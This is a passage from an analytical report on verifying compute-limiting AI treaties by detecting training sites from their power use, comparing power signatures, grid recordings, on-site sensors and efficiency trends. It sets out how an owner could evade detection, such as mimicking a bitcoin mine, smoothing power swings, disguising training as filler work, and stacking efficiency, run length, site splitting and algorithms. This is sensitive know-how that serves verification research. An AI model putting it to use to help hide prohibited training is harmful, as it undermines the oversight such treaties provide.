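A site can also change its use while keeping its power supply. EIA notes that two mines in Rockdale, Texas (the town in SatVu's thermal image), each planned for up to 500 MW, occupy the site of a former aluminium smelter. Grid planners expect mines to be converted to AI next. In its industry alert *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), NERC recommends a new reliability review when an owner turns a mine into an AI training site. NERC also tells planners to ask each owner what share of a site is for training, inference or mining. Following the alert isn't mandatory, and an owner who wants to hide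 a site's use could give a false answer.

Power readings over days or weeks can help identify a cryptocurrency mine. *Large Loads* (Meier, Wright and colleagues, 2026), a report for grid engineers, explains that miners run at full power until electricity costs more than the coins are worth, and then shut down. They can return from 1% to full power in between 20 seconds and 20 minutes. Data-centre owners rarely respond to prices, because computing earns them far more than they could save. But a training site could imitate a mine with little delay. If it paused for the 100 hours a year when prices were highest, a 100-day run would take only about a day longer. Missing backup equipment doesn't prove that a site is a mine either, because although most mines do without it to save money, a training site can too.

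Heavy industry is easier to recognise from above, but its power use can look similar to that of AI training. An aluminium smelter runs day and night because the metal in its cells would freeze during a long outage. A steelworks with an electric arc furnace has large, irregular swings in power use as the scrap shifts and melts.

| Use | Power over hours and days | Power over seconds |
|---|---|---|
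| AI training | High for weeks, with sudden drops when something fails | Regular swings, unless smoothed |
| Serving AI users | Varies with the number of requests | Irregular |
| Ordinary data centre | Flat for storage, a daily cycle for computing | Steady |
| Bitcoin mining | Flat, with shutdowns when electricity is expensive | Steady |
| Aluminium smelting | Flat | Steady |
| Steelmaking in an arc furnace | Batches of about an hour | Large, irregular swings |
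| Hydrogen production | Flat, or follows prices or renewable supply | Mostly steady |

### Why thousands of chips pause together

Training proceeds in steps. Usually, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and works on its own share of the data. It makes predictions, measures the errors and calculates how to adjust the weights. All the groups then average their adjustments to keep the copies identical, and no group can start the next step until this exchange finishes. The chips draw close to their full rated power while they calculate and not much more than idle power while they wait. Because they all wait at the same time, the whole site's power draw falls during each exchange and rises again when calculation resumes.

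Choukse, Warrier and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia describe these power swings in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), using data from a real training job on H100 servers. Most of the variation was between 0.2 and 3 cycles a second. They put the swings at tens of megawatts within one data centre in extreme cases, and at tens or hundreds of megawatts for the largest jobs. Training also has longer interruptions. When the system saves a copy of the model, power drops steeply and returns tens of seconds later, according to Uptime Intelligence's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026). A single failed machine can also stop the whole job. Meier and colleagues report that such a failure can remove 30–50% of the active load, and that jobs stop and restart tens of times a day.

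The most useful public measurement comes from a NERC white paper, which an engineer at Missouri's utility regulator attached to her *Corrected Surrebuttal Testimony of Claire M. Eubanks, P.E.* (2025). It shows the power draw of a 50 MW block in a 200 MW site at the start of a training run. The block draws as much power as a 10²⁶ FLOP run on H100s. At its fastest, power changed by 1.9 times the reference level per second for about a quarter of a second. If the reference level is the block's 50 MW, that is a change of about 24 MW.

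NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) also reports "significant oscillations that occur in seconds" at large computing loads, but doesn't give their size in megawatts or attribute them specifically to training.

Experts disagree about whether serving users causes similar swings. Meier and colleagues describe drops of 80–90% in under a second, while Uptime Intelligence and the NERC white paper report no comparable pattern. These sources may be describing different scales. If 10,000 servers each swing by 80% of their power at unrelated times, most of the swings cancel out and the total typically varies by 80% ÷ √10,000 = 0.8%. If the same servers are training one model, they swing together and the total varies by the full 80%. A large, regular swing in a whole site's power is therefore strong evidence of one synchronised job. That job need not be AI, since many scientific simulations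 on supercomputers also compute and exchange results in step.

### Who could record the swings

Satellites can't detect the rapid power swings that occur during training. A 50 MW site circulates roughly a tonne of cooling water every second, and the heat from a half-second burst spreads through that water and barely affects the chillers outside. Ordinary electricity records are also too coarse to show the swings. Choukse and colleagues note that utilities usually compare planned and actual use over 5 to 15 minutes, and a 15-minute average can cover 900 training steps.

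In principle, an observer elsewhere on the same grid could look for the effect of training's power swings on the grid's frequency, which anyone can measure at a wall socket. In January 2019, a faulty power plant in Florida caused swings of about 200 MW, which spread through the eastern American grid until operators disconnected the plant. A training site's effect would be far weaker. On a grid with 500 GW of running generators, a 25 MW swing once a second would change the frequency by less than a ten-thousandth of a hertz, while the frequency normally varies by hundredths of a hertz. The swings would be easier to detect on a small grid or close to the site.

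This leaves fast recorders at the site's own grid connection. NERC now recommends them for computing sites, and the Missouri utility Evergy requires high-speed monitoring at its large customers, according to Eubanks. Such recordings could show whether a site is training AI, but they belong to the host country's utilities, so a foreign government would need the utilities' cooperation or a spy to get them.

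Records from several sites could also expose a training run that its owner has split among them. Meier and colleagues explain that when one data centre in a shared job loses power, it signals the others to pause. If two distant sites repeatedly stopped and restarted together without a fault on the grid between them, they would probably be training the same model.

### Smoothing

Data-centre owners are already removing these swings, for reasons unrelated to secrecy. Transmission lines and generators naturally oscillate at certain frequencies, some of which are within the range of the training swings. A load that varies at one of these frequencies can build up a dangerous oscillation, so utilities limit how much a load may vary. In an example from Choukse and colleagues, a job drawing 100 MW may vary by only 10 MW.

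They compare three ways to meet such limits:

- Software gives waiting chips useless multiplications to do. The authors' own version could hold a chip at full power and slowed training by less than 5%, but it wastes energy.
- Nvidia's GB200 chips have a setting that stops power from falling below a chosen floor, up to 90% of the chip's rating. Short peaks can still reach 110%, so a variation of at least 20% remains. With a 90% floor, a simulation based on the real training job used 10.5% more energy.
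- Batteries or capacitors charge while the chips wait and discharge while they calculate. This wastes little energy and can even lower the site's peak demand.

The storage needed to smooth the fastest power swings can be small. Supplying 25 MW for half a second takes 3.5 kilowatt-hours, a small fraction of what an electric car's battery holds, although the equipment has to deliver it very quickly. Smoothing the start or stop of a whole run takes much more storage, so Choukse and colleagues recommend combining storage with controls on the chips.

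Oracle chose software to smooth power spikes in its cloud service. It explains in *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* that the smoothing feature built into newer Nvidia cabinets lasts only one to two years, depending on use. Choukse and colleagues consider the feature's expected life reasonable for chips that last about five years. The disagreement matters to a cloud company but hardly to a secret project, since a 100-day training run would finish well within even the shorter estimate.

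Smoothing is likely to spread as grid rules tighten. NERC's planned reliability standards could take effect in 2027 if FERC approves them, according to E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of 'significant risks' to grid*. A well-smoothed training site has an almost flat load, like a bitcoin mine's. Power swings would be good evidence of training, but their absence would be only weak evidence against it. An owner who wanted to remove the swings could buy smoothing equipment openly and cite grid stability as the reason.

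### Would other hardware swing too?

The pauses come from the training method, so changing the processor wouldn't remove them. An optical or superconducting machine that trained one model on many processors would still have to combine their results after each step. The frequency and size of the power swings would change.

Suppose a training step takes one second, with 0.9 seconds of calculation and 0.1 seconds of waiting. A processor ten times as fast on the same network would calculate for 0.09 seconds and still wait for 0.1. The site would then complete about five steps a second instead of one, and its processors would spend more than half their time waiting. An analyst checking only frequencies between 0.2 and 3 cycles a second would miss the main frequency.

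The depth of the power swings depends on how much of the equipment slows down during the wait. GPUs use much less power when idle, but lasers may have to stay on, and a superconducting computer's refrigeration plant runs continuously. If 80% of a site's power goes to equipment that never slows down, the swings can't exceed 20% of the site's power. Efficiency also makes the swings smaller. If the whole facility is ten times as efficient, a 25 MW swing falls to 2.5 MW, which is easy to confuse with motors switching on and off in a factory.

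Developers could also change the training method. Choukse and colleagues urge them to explore less synchronised training to protect the grid. In existing versions, chips carry on without waiting for each other, which can make the model less accurate or slower to train. A developer hiding a run might accept those drawbacks.

### What sensors inside a declared site could add

If the owner lets inspectors in, they can measure power at individual cabinets, on the computers' side of any central battery. They can also find out which chips the site uses, so they don't have to guess how much computation each megawatt represents.

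Baker and colleagues propose using such measurements to check an owner's declaration of what a site's computers did. Inspectors would rerun samples of the declared work on a small cluster that both sides trust, then calculate how much power all the declared work should have needed and compare that with the sensor readings. If a site drew 50 MW and the declared work accounted for only 40 MW, the remaining 10 MW would be enough for about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days on H100s. The scheme's network taps would provide a separate check.

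This method isn't ready to use. Baker and colleagues list unsolved problems, including how to predict a job's power use accurately, protect sensors from tampering, and spot code or data designed to fool the reruns. Even a 10% uncertainty at a 1,500 MW campus is 150 MW, enough to power three 10²⁶ FLOP runs on H100s. An owner could also pass off secret training as the useless multiplications that smoothing software runs to keep power use steady, so inspectors would have to check this filler work as carefully as the real work.

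Unfamiliar hardware would make the accounts harder to check. Inspectors would need a trusted machine of the same type to learn how much power each job takes, and the owner might have the only ones. However, external sensors don't depend on security features built into the processor, and Koopmanschap and Barten think they might work for chips without them. Where doubt remains, they would fall back on switching the hardware off and would keep checking that it stays off. A power meter can check this for any kind of processor.

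## How much more efficient hardware would have to be

The efficiency gain that would hide a site from a given detection method is a simple ratio:

required facility-level multiplier = facility power on current hardware ÷ detection floor

A 100-day training run of 10²⁶ FLOP draws 50 MW on H100s. The usual floor for satellite detection is 10 MW, so hardware would have to be five times as efficient as the H100 to bring the run down to that floor. Larger runs or better detection raise the requirement to hundreds or thousands of times.

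### The multiplier for different runs and sites

| Run or site | Power on current hardware | To reach 10 MW | To reach 1 MW | To reach 0.1 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.5 MW | Already below | Already below | 5× |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 5 MW | Already below | 5× | 50× |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 50 MW | 5× | 50× | 500× |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 500 MW | 50× | 500× | 5,000× |
| Site where xAI trained Grok 3 | 150 MW | 15× | 150× | 1,500× |
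| Very large site in late 2026 | 1 GW | 100× | 1,000× | 10,000× |
| Largest run forecast for 2030 | 4 GW | 400× | 4,000× | 40,000× |

The first four rows assume H100s and 100 days. The public evidence supports only the 10 MW column. The other two show how much harder hiding would become if governments learned to find much smaller sites.

The efficiency gain a manufacturer reports for a new processor depends on which old one it is compared with. On GB200 chips with 8-bit numbers, the 10²⁶ run takes 21 MW, so hardware would have to be only 2.1 times as efficient to bring it down to 10 MW. A machine that cuts a site's power 100-fold compared with H100s cuts it only about 42-fold compared with GB200s.

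An owner who wanted a safety margin would aim for hardware more than five times as efficient. The detection floor could be as low as 3.2 MW, because the one published test included no sites between that size and 10 MW, and the hardware would then have to be 16 times as efficient. If the developer also ran all the preliminary experiments at the secret site, the site would draw an average of about 137 MW over a year. The hardware would then have to be 14 times as efficient for a 10 MW floor and 43 times as efficient for a 3.2 MW floor.

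According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* would each ban training above 10²⁷ FLOP and require a licence above 10²⁵ FLOP. Breaking the ban at a single 10 MW site in 100 days would take hardware 50 times as efficient as today's. The same site could train a model just above the licence threshold with existing hardware.

### Ordinary chips and a fixed limit

If a treaty's limit stays the same, the makers of conventional chips gradually supply the missing efficiency. The time they need is

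years = log(required multiplier) ÷ log(1 + yearly efficiency gain).

Estimates of the yearly gain in energy efficiency range from about 26% to 40%. The higher figure comes from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), which found that the efficiency of leading AI chips had doubled every two years in 16-bit arithmetic. EPRI notes that this trend rests on only nine widely used chips, with a confidence interval of 30–60%. The lower figure comes from a broader set of at least 47 graphics processors made between 2010 and 2023, and has a narrower interval of 23–29%. Recent chips vary too much to show which estimate is better. Nvidia's B200 improved on the H100 by 27% a year, while Google's sixth-generation TPU was 67% more efficient than the TPU v5e after just over a year.

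| Required multiplier | Years at 26% a year | Years at 40% a year | Date at 40%, counting from the H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 7 | 5 | 2027 |
| 50× | 17 | 12 | 2034 |
| 500× | 27 | 18 | 2041 |

The dates assume that the efficiency of the rest of the site improves as fast as that of the chips. Epoch AI's records of computing capacity and power at the largest sites suggest that this is roughly true, since they also imply efficiency gains of about 40% a year. Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers adds a further gain that the 16-bit chip trend doesn't include, so the power needed for a 10²⁶ run could fall to 10 MW somewhat earlier than the table shows.

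### Google's plans for Omaha

Google's Omaha campus is a current example of how quickly conventional hardware can improve. Epoch AI estimates that it has 237 MW of IT power for 199,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1,190 watts each. With two more buildings, the campus should have 395 MW for 904,000 H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2028, or about 440 watts each. That would be a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency in two years, much faster than 40% a year.

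Much of this speed comes from an inefficient starting point. The first Omaha building uses nearly 2,000 watts of IT power per H100-equivalent, while an actual H100 needs 1,274. The last building should use about 200 watts, or roughly 240 for the whole facility at a peak PUE of 1.2. An H100 site uses 1,500 watts per H100, so this would be a sixfold gain in a little under six years, or just under 40% a year.

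Chips like those in the last building could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 100 days on about 5 MW, if they achieved the 28% utilisation assumed earlier for 8-bit training. Conventional hardware may therefore bring a run of this size below the satellite floor by 2028. This projection is very uncertain, because the land for the last two buildings was still empty in May 2026. Around June 2026, Epoch AI expected the campus to have only 320,000 H100-equivalents when finished in mid-2027.

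The campus itself will become easier to see because its total IT power should rise by two thirds. Its computing capacity should grow 4.5-fold, while the power used per unit of capacity falls 2.7-fold.

### A frontier that keeps moving

As chips become more efficient, a run of exactly 10²⁶ FLOP needs less power every year, which makes it harder to detect. The largest run in the world has still needed more power over time, because developers have increased compute much faster than engineers have improved efficiency. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training compute would grow roughly 3,000-fold by 2030 if the recent trend continued, while five years of 40% annual gains in efficiency would offset only a factor of 5.4.

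The power draw of the largest run stays constant from year to year if compute grows as fast as the product of efficiency and run length. At the historical growth rates of 40% a year for efficiency and 26% a year for run length, that product grows about 1.8 times a year (1.4 × 1.26). The largest runs would begin to draw less power only if compute grew more slowly than that.

Growth can also absorb a sudden jump in efficiency. Suppose a new processor cut the power of any given run 100-fold, and a developer replaced a 1 GW site with a 10 MW one. If power then grew at its historical rate of 2.2 times a year, the developer's largest site would be back at 1 GW after

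log 100 ÷ log 2.2 ≈ 5.8 years.

The effect of a tenfold jump in efficiency would last just under three years, and that of a thousandfold jump nearly nine. These are long gaps for a government that relies on satellites. After the 100-fold jump, the site would take about three years to pass 100 MW, the size below which Epoch AI's public search starts to miss data centres.

How long the gap lasts depends partly on the price of the new processors. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu calculated in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) that an H100 costing $30,000 uses only about $3,000 of electricity in five years. A processor that needed almost no electricity but cost as much per FLOP would therefore make computing less than 10% cheaper, and its buyer couldn't afford to fill a gigawatt site with it straight away. If the processor were also much cheaper, the site might never shrink.

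Growth in compute may also stop before it has offset the jump in efficiency. EPRI expects the current fourfold yearly growth to slow "almost certainly by the 2030s". Without a jump in efficiency, six years of growth at the historical rate would take a 1 GW run past 100 GW, or about 8% of American generating capacity. If unconventional hardware arrived after a slowdown, it could leave the largest sites permanently small.

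A treaty that caps training compute would stop the largest legal run from growing, but hardware would keep improving unless the treaty restricted that too. If hardware efficiency improves by 40% a year, the power needed for the smallest violation falls 29-fold in ten years. Lowering the limit would make violations harder to detect, because the smallest one would need even less power. Raising the limit by 40% a year would keep violations equally visible, but it would also permit increasingly capable models.

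### How far conventional chips can go

Efficiency can't improve at this rate for ever. Ho and colleagues estimated the limit for conventional digital chips from two unavoidable costs: switching transistors and charging the wires between them. In their model,

energy per FLOP = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²).

Ho and colleagues base their estimate of the energy per switch on Landauer's limit for erasing a bit. A transistor operating that close to the limit would make too many errors, so they allow for roughly 10 to 350 times as much energy. They take the number of switches from the design of a 4-bit multiplier, which needs about 300 transistors. If a tenth of them switch in each operation, one FLOP takes 30 switches. Control circuits and other overheads could raise that to 3,000.

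Each switch also charges at least one wire. The capacitance of a metre of wire has barely changed in the past decade or two, and Ho and colleagues assume that engineers could reduce it at most tenfold. Smaller transistors would allow shorter wires. The energy used depends on the square of the voltage, which could fall from about 0.7 volts to between 0.1 and 0.6. In the middle of these ranges, switches and wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per FLOP.

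Ho and colleagues then drew many random combinations of values from the ranges. The typical result was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule with 4-bit numbers. The size of a multiplier circuit grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit FLOP takes about 16 times more energy than a 4-bit one, and the limit becomes 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule. An H100 achieves 1.4 × 10¹², so efficiency could still improve by a factor of about 207, with an uncertainty of about fivefold in either direction. EPRI rounds this to a median of 200 and a range of 50 to 1,000.

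If a whole facility became 200 times as energy-efficient, a 100-day training run would draw 0.25 MW for 10²⁶ FLOP and 2.5 MW for 10²⁷ FLOP. Conventional chips alone could thus bring both runs below the satellite floor. If their efficiency improved by 40% a year, they would reach the 200-fold limit around 2038, 16 years after the H100. At 26% a year, it would take 23 years. For a treaty with a fixed limit, the main danger of unconventional hardware, such as photonic, analog or superconducting machines, is that it could produce the same gain much sooner.

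The estimate may be too low for a treaty that counts every FLOP equally, whatever the number format. If developers learned to train frontier models with 4-bit numbers, the limit would be about 3,400 times the FLOP per joule that an H100 achieves with 16-bit numbers. The estimate may also be too high, because it is based on the short wires inside an arithmetic unit and largely leaves out the energy needed to fetch data from external memory. By Ho and colleagues' figures, fetching a single bit currently takes about 5 × 10⁻¹² joules, over 30 times the energy of a 16-bit FLOP.

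The ceiling doesn't apply to unconventional hardware. Ho and colleagues exclude analog and optical computing, processors that calculate inside their memory, and reversible logic, which recovers energy instead of releasing it as heat. They also assume that chips run at ordinary temperatures, so the ceiling doesn't cover superconducting circuits.

Landauer's limit is the only general bound left, and it is too low to rule out any of the efficiency gains in the first table. If each FLOP erases 1,000 bits, as assumed earlier, the limit is about 1.5 million times below the power an H100 site uses, while the largest multiplier in the table is 40,000.

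### Longer runs and more sites

An owner can also reduce a site's power without better hardware:

power per site = current facility power ÷ (facility-level multiplier × increase in run length × number of sites)

According to EPRI, the longest disclosed training run among recent large models is Falcon-180B's, at 180 days. EPRI also cites a 2022 estimate that runs stop being worthwhile only after 14 to 15 months, later than the nine months mentioned earlier. Spreading 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s over 15 months would reduce the power draw to about 11 MW, almost down to the satellite floor.

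Dividing the work among several sites helps in the same way. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* (2025) describes a 10 GW training run spread over about a dozen sites, with thousands of kilometres between them. Each site would still draw more than 800 MW. A 50 MW run divided the same way would draw just over 4 MW per site.

This calculation is somewhat too favorable to the owner, because communication between distant sites slows training and so raises the total power needed. More sites also give inspectors more chances to find one. If inspectors had a 20% chance of finding each of 12 sites, and the chances were independent, they would find at least one 93% of the time. An owner gains from splitting a run only if smaller sites are much harder to find.

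In the extreme case, volunteers could train a model together over the ordinary internet, without any large site. Epoch AI finds that such training is growing about 20-fold a year but is unlikely this decade to gather as much compute as frontier training uses. One obstacle is that a typical home connection can upload only about 60 megabits a second. Epoch AI's finding is less reassuring for a treaty that sets its limit far below the frontier.

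### Better algorithms

Better algorithms reduce the number of FLOP needed to train a model with given abilities, but they don't change the power needed for a given number of FLOP. As Koopmanschap and Barten point out, a treaty meant to prevent certain abilities would therefore have to keep lowering its FLOP limit. The training runs it prohibits would then become harder to find.

The power needed to train a model of a given quality can fall within months from well above the satellite floor to well below it, without a new generation of chips. According to EPRI, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about a tenth of the compute of Meta's Llama 3 405B, using around 3 MW, and V3 matched or surpassed the older model on benchmarks. At 1,500 watts per chip, the 16,000 H100s that Meta used would have drawn 24 MW. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, five months after Meta's model.

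Researchers disagree about how fast algorithms improve in general. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found that the compute needed fell two- to sixfold each year, and EPRI cites a figure of about threefold. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed fourfold in 2025. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for later models that matched the abilities of earlier ones with less compute. The reductions ranged from twofold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold, but the paper calls this method "quite unreliable" because there were few suitable models.

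Part of the dispute is over whether algorithmic progress is steady or comes from a few large steps. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) examines an earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, or about 2.7-fold a year. It attributes 72% of the gain it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to a single change, the switch from the LSTM, an older design, to the transformer, the basis of today's language models. Most of the rest came from better balancing model size against the amount of training data. At small scales, around 10¹⁶ FLOP, the ten-year gain could be only 20-fold, less than the gain from hardware in the same period.

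*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay that draws on this work, estimates that core algorithms, excluding the transformer itself, have improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. Its author reports no experience training language models, and the figure leaves out better training data, which can save a lot of compute. But the essay's point about double counting is useful. If engineers adapt their software to a chip with a shorter number format, they may credit the saving to algorithms when it also appears in the chip's rated speed. Anyone who multiplies the two gains will then overestimate how much power a developer can save.

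The choice of rate strongly affects how long detection keeps working. The table combines each rate with chips that improve by 40% a year.

| Yearly reduction in compute for the same abilities | Yearly reduction in power | Years to a 5× reduction | Years to a 50× reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (a limit fixed in FLOP) | 1.4× | 4.8 | 11.6 |
| 1.3× (*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*) | 1.8× | 2.7 | 6.5 |
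| 3× (EPRI) | 4.2× | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| 10× (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*) | 14× | 0.6 | 1.5 |

### A combined example

Small savings add up quickly because they multiply. A 100-day run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the highest limit among the treaty proposals, would take 500 MW at a single H100 site. Its owner could make the following changes one after another:

| Change | Power divided by | Power per site |
|---|---|---|
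| None | – | 500 MW |
| GB200 chips and 8-bit numbers | 2.4 | 210 MW |
| 300 days instead of 100 | 3 | 70 MW |
| Four sites instead of one | 4 | 17 MW |
| Algorithms that need a third of the compute | 3 | 6 MW |

After the first three changes, each site needs a further facility-level multiplier of only 1.7 to reach 10 MW, compared with 50 at the start. The better algorithms then bring each site below the floor without unconventional hardware. They also reduce the run to about 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the owner could stay within the treaty's limit and still train a model as capable as the one the treaty was meant to prevent.

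If the owner skipped the algorithmic step and replaced the GB200s with hardware that cut total site power tenfold, each of the four sites would draw less than 2 MW.

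## Why an efficient processor saves less at the level of the facility

A new processor usually improves energy efficiency much less for the whole facility than for the chip alone, because chips use less than half the power in a current AI data centre.

### Where the power goes

A breakdown that Epoch AI published in December 2025 describes a site full of Nvidia GB200 chips at peak load. It multiplies the chips' power by 1.53 to include the rest of each server, by 1.14 to include other computing equipment, and by a peak PUE of 1.4:

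1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4 ≈ 2.44.

The chips therefore take 1 ÷ 2.44, or about 41%, of facility power.

| Part of the site | Share of facility power (rounded) |
|---|---|
| AI chips, including the memory in the same package | 41% |
| Rest of the server: host processors, links between chips, storage | 22% |
| Switches between servers, management computers | 9% |
| Cooling, power-supply losses, lighting | 29% |

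These shares come from specifications and reference designs, but server measurements roughly agree. *TokenPowerBench* (2025) recorded each component's power while servers ran finished models, and found that GPUs typically took over 60% of the energy. Epoch AI's factor of 1.53 implies a GPU share of 65%. Cooling's share varies more between sites. Across 96 AI data centres, Epoch AI puts facility power 20–50% above IT power, so cooling and supply losses take between 17% and 33% of the total.

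### From the chip to the facility

Suppose the equipment that a new processor replaces uses a share f of the site's power, and the new processor does the same work with m times less energy. The remaining share, 1 − f, stays as it was, and f shrinks to f ÷ m. Therefore

facility-level multiplier = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ m).

Computer scientists know this formula as Amdahl's law, which limits how much a program speeds up when only part of it gets faster.

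The right value of f depends on the cooling. If cooling and supply losses shrink in proportion to IT power, the PUE cancels out and f is the chips' share of IT power. With Epoch AI's factor of 1.74 for servers and networking, f is 1 ÷ 1.74, or about 0.575. A processor ten times as efficient then gives

1 ÷ (0.425 + 0.0575) ≈ 2.1,

and a processor that used no electricity at all would give only 1 ÷ 0.425 ≈ 2.35. If the cooling plant drew the same power as before, f would be 0.41 and the two results would be 1.6 and 1.7.

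| Share replaced (f) | m = 2 | m = 10 | m = 100 | No electricity at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 (cooling unchanged) | 1.3× | 1.6× | 1.7× | 1.7× |
| 0.575 (cooling shrinks too) | 1.4× | 2.1× | 2.3× | 2.35× |
| 0.80 | 1.7× | 3.6× | 4.8× | 5× |
| 0.95 | 1.9× | 6.9× | 17× | 20× |
| 0.99 | 2.0× | 9.2× | 50× | 100× |

Past a certain point, improving the chip saves little more power at the site. At f = 0.575, raising m from 10 to 100 cuts the site's power by only another 11%. Cutting site power 15-fold, enough to bring the site where xAI trained Grok 3 down to 10 MW, requires f above 93% however efficient the processor is, and cutting it 100-fold requires f above 99%. This limit matters less for smaller runs, because a 10²⁶ FLOP run on GB200 chips with 8-bit numbers is already within about a factor of two of the satellite floor.

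The assumption about cooling is reasonable for a site built around the new hardware, since less heat needs fewer chillers. Assuming that the rest of the server also uses less power would be riskier. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) estimates the energy used to train Olmo 3, an open model, by multiplying the GPUs' energy by 1.74 and then by a PUE of 1.2. This comes to about 1,350 watts per H100 for the main training of the larger version, close to the 1,500-watt baseline, but 850 watts for one later stage in which the GPUs drew less power. The fixed multiplier lowers the estimate for host processors and switches along with the GPUs, although much of this equipment keeps running whether or not the GPUs are busy.

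### Inside the chip

A new processor also may not replace everything that draws the chip's 41%, because part of that power goes to storing and moving numbers. *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) lists energy figures for Nvidia's A100, the H100's predecessor. The table converts them to picojoules (pJ, 10⁻¹² joules) per 16-bit number. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor.

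| Operation on an A100 | Energy | Relative to a matrix FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| One FLOP in a matrix unit | 0.7 pJ | 1× |
| One FLOP in a vector unit, for other calculations | 13 pJ | 19× |
| Moving a number from memory beside the arithmetic units | 25 pJ | 36× |
| Moving a number from the cache that the whole chip shares | 75 pJ | 110× |
| Moving a number from HBM | 210 pJ | 300× |
| Sending a number over a link to another GPU | 130 pJ | 180× |

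The ratio is slightly worse on the H100. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.52 pJ per FLOP and 11.68 pJ per bit from HBM, so fetching one 16-bit number takes about as much energy as 360 FLOP.

Reviews often give a larger gap between the energy of a memory access and that of an arithmetic operation. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, put it at about a thousandfold, but their figures are for a much older generation of chips and for ordinary memory instead of HBM. The trend is more useful than the exact ratio. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) reports that the energy of arithmetic fell about threefold between that generation and a recent one, while the energy of an access to ordinary memory stayed the same.

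Better memory chips would save only part of the energy used to get data from memory. Karfakis and colleagues assign 13.1 pJ to each bit from an A100's HBM. The memory accounts for 4.6 pJ of this, and overhead on the processor chip accounts for the other 8.5 pJ.

Training saves much of the energy of moving data by reusing numbers. When a chip multiplies two matrices of 8,192 rows and columns, it uses each number in 8,192 multiplications but needs to fetch it only a few times. *Joule is FLOP* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that data movement takes 17.9% of a B200's energy during this operation. This consists of 8.0% for the shared cache, 3.8% for HBM, 3.1% for transfers between the chip's two halves, and 3.0% for delivery to the arithmetic units. A rewritten program cut data movement's share to 12.6% and the chip's energy use by 5.5%.

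At 35% utilisation, an H100 performs 0.35 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At 0.52 pJ per FLOP, this arithmetic takes about 180 watts, which is 26% of the chip's rated power and 14% of its IT power of 1,274 watts. By this rough estimate, an optical processor that did the same arithmetic using no energy and left everything else unchanged would have a facility-level multiplier of only about 1.2. The power used by its data converters would lower that further.

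The B200 figures are more favourable. If everything except data movement counts as arithmetic, arithmetic accounts for 82% of the chip's energy and 47% of IT power, and the multiplier is 1.9. But that share includes power the chip draws even when idle, and the figures assume the whole run is one large, efficient matrix multiplication.

### Why training moves so much data

A finished model needs its weights and some working memory. A model in training needs much more:

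- Activations are the intermediate results of each layer. The chips keep them until they calculate how each weight contributed to the errors.
- Gradients are the results of that calculation, one for each weight.
- Optimiser state is a record of past gradients, usually two numbers per weight, which the training program uses to decide how far to adjust each weight.

Training commonly takes 16 bytes of memory per weight: 2 for the working copy, 2 for the gradient, 4 for a more precise copy and 8 for the optimiser state. Llama 3 405B would therefore need about 6.5 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of 81 H100s before storing any activations. The finished model takes about 0.8 terabytes.

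Using most of the optimiser state takes little energy, because the chips do so only once per training step, after each weight has taken part in millions of operations. But its size forces engineers to divide the model among many chips. These chips often split the multiplication within each layer, so they have to exchange partial results in every layer, both when making predictions and when calculating gradients. To save memory, they may also discard activations and recalculate them later, which uses extra energy.

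A faster processor wouldn't reduce this traffic and might spend more of its time waiting for it. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026), which examines how finished models run, points out that chips draw some power even while they wait. Newer hardware can therefore improve efficiency less than its buyer expects, or even make it worse.

### Optical links

The calculations so far hold the rest of the site fixed, but its designers could improve that too. If each part i takes a share sᵢ of the power and improves by a factor mᵢ, the formula becomes

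facility-level multiplier = 1 ÷ (s₁ ÷ m₁ + s₂ ÷ m₂ + …).

Links that carry data as light are one candidate. They are separate from optical processors, and could connect ordinary GPUs. Ding and Diep (2025), of the optical-link company Celestial AI, modelled training on the company's network and found 60–90% savings in communication energy. For a model with a trillion weights, they list these amounts for one batch of 3,072 text sequences:

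| Type of communication | Conventional network | Optical network |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting layers between chips | 1,026 kJ | 190 kJ |
| Moving data to external memory | 4,032 kJ | 1,008 kJ |
| Passing results between groups of layers | 64 kJ | 12 kJ |
| Total | 5,122 kJ | 1,210 kJ |

The optical network's 76% saving applies only to communication, which uses a small part of the energy. If each sequence has 2,048 tokens, the batch takes about 3.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 162,000 kJ at the H100 baseline of 4.3 pJ per FLOP for the whole site. Communication would then account for 3% of the total, and the optical network would cut the total by 2.4%. The network's real share is probably higher, since switches draw power even when little data passes through them.

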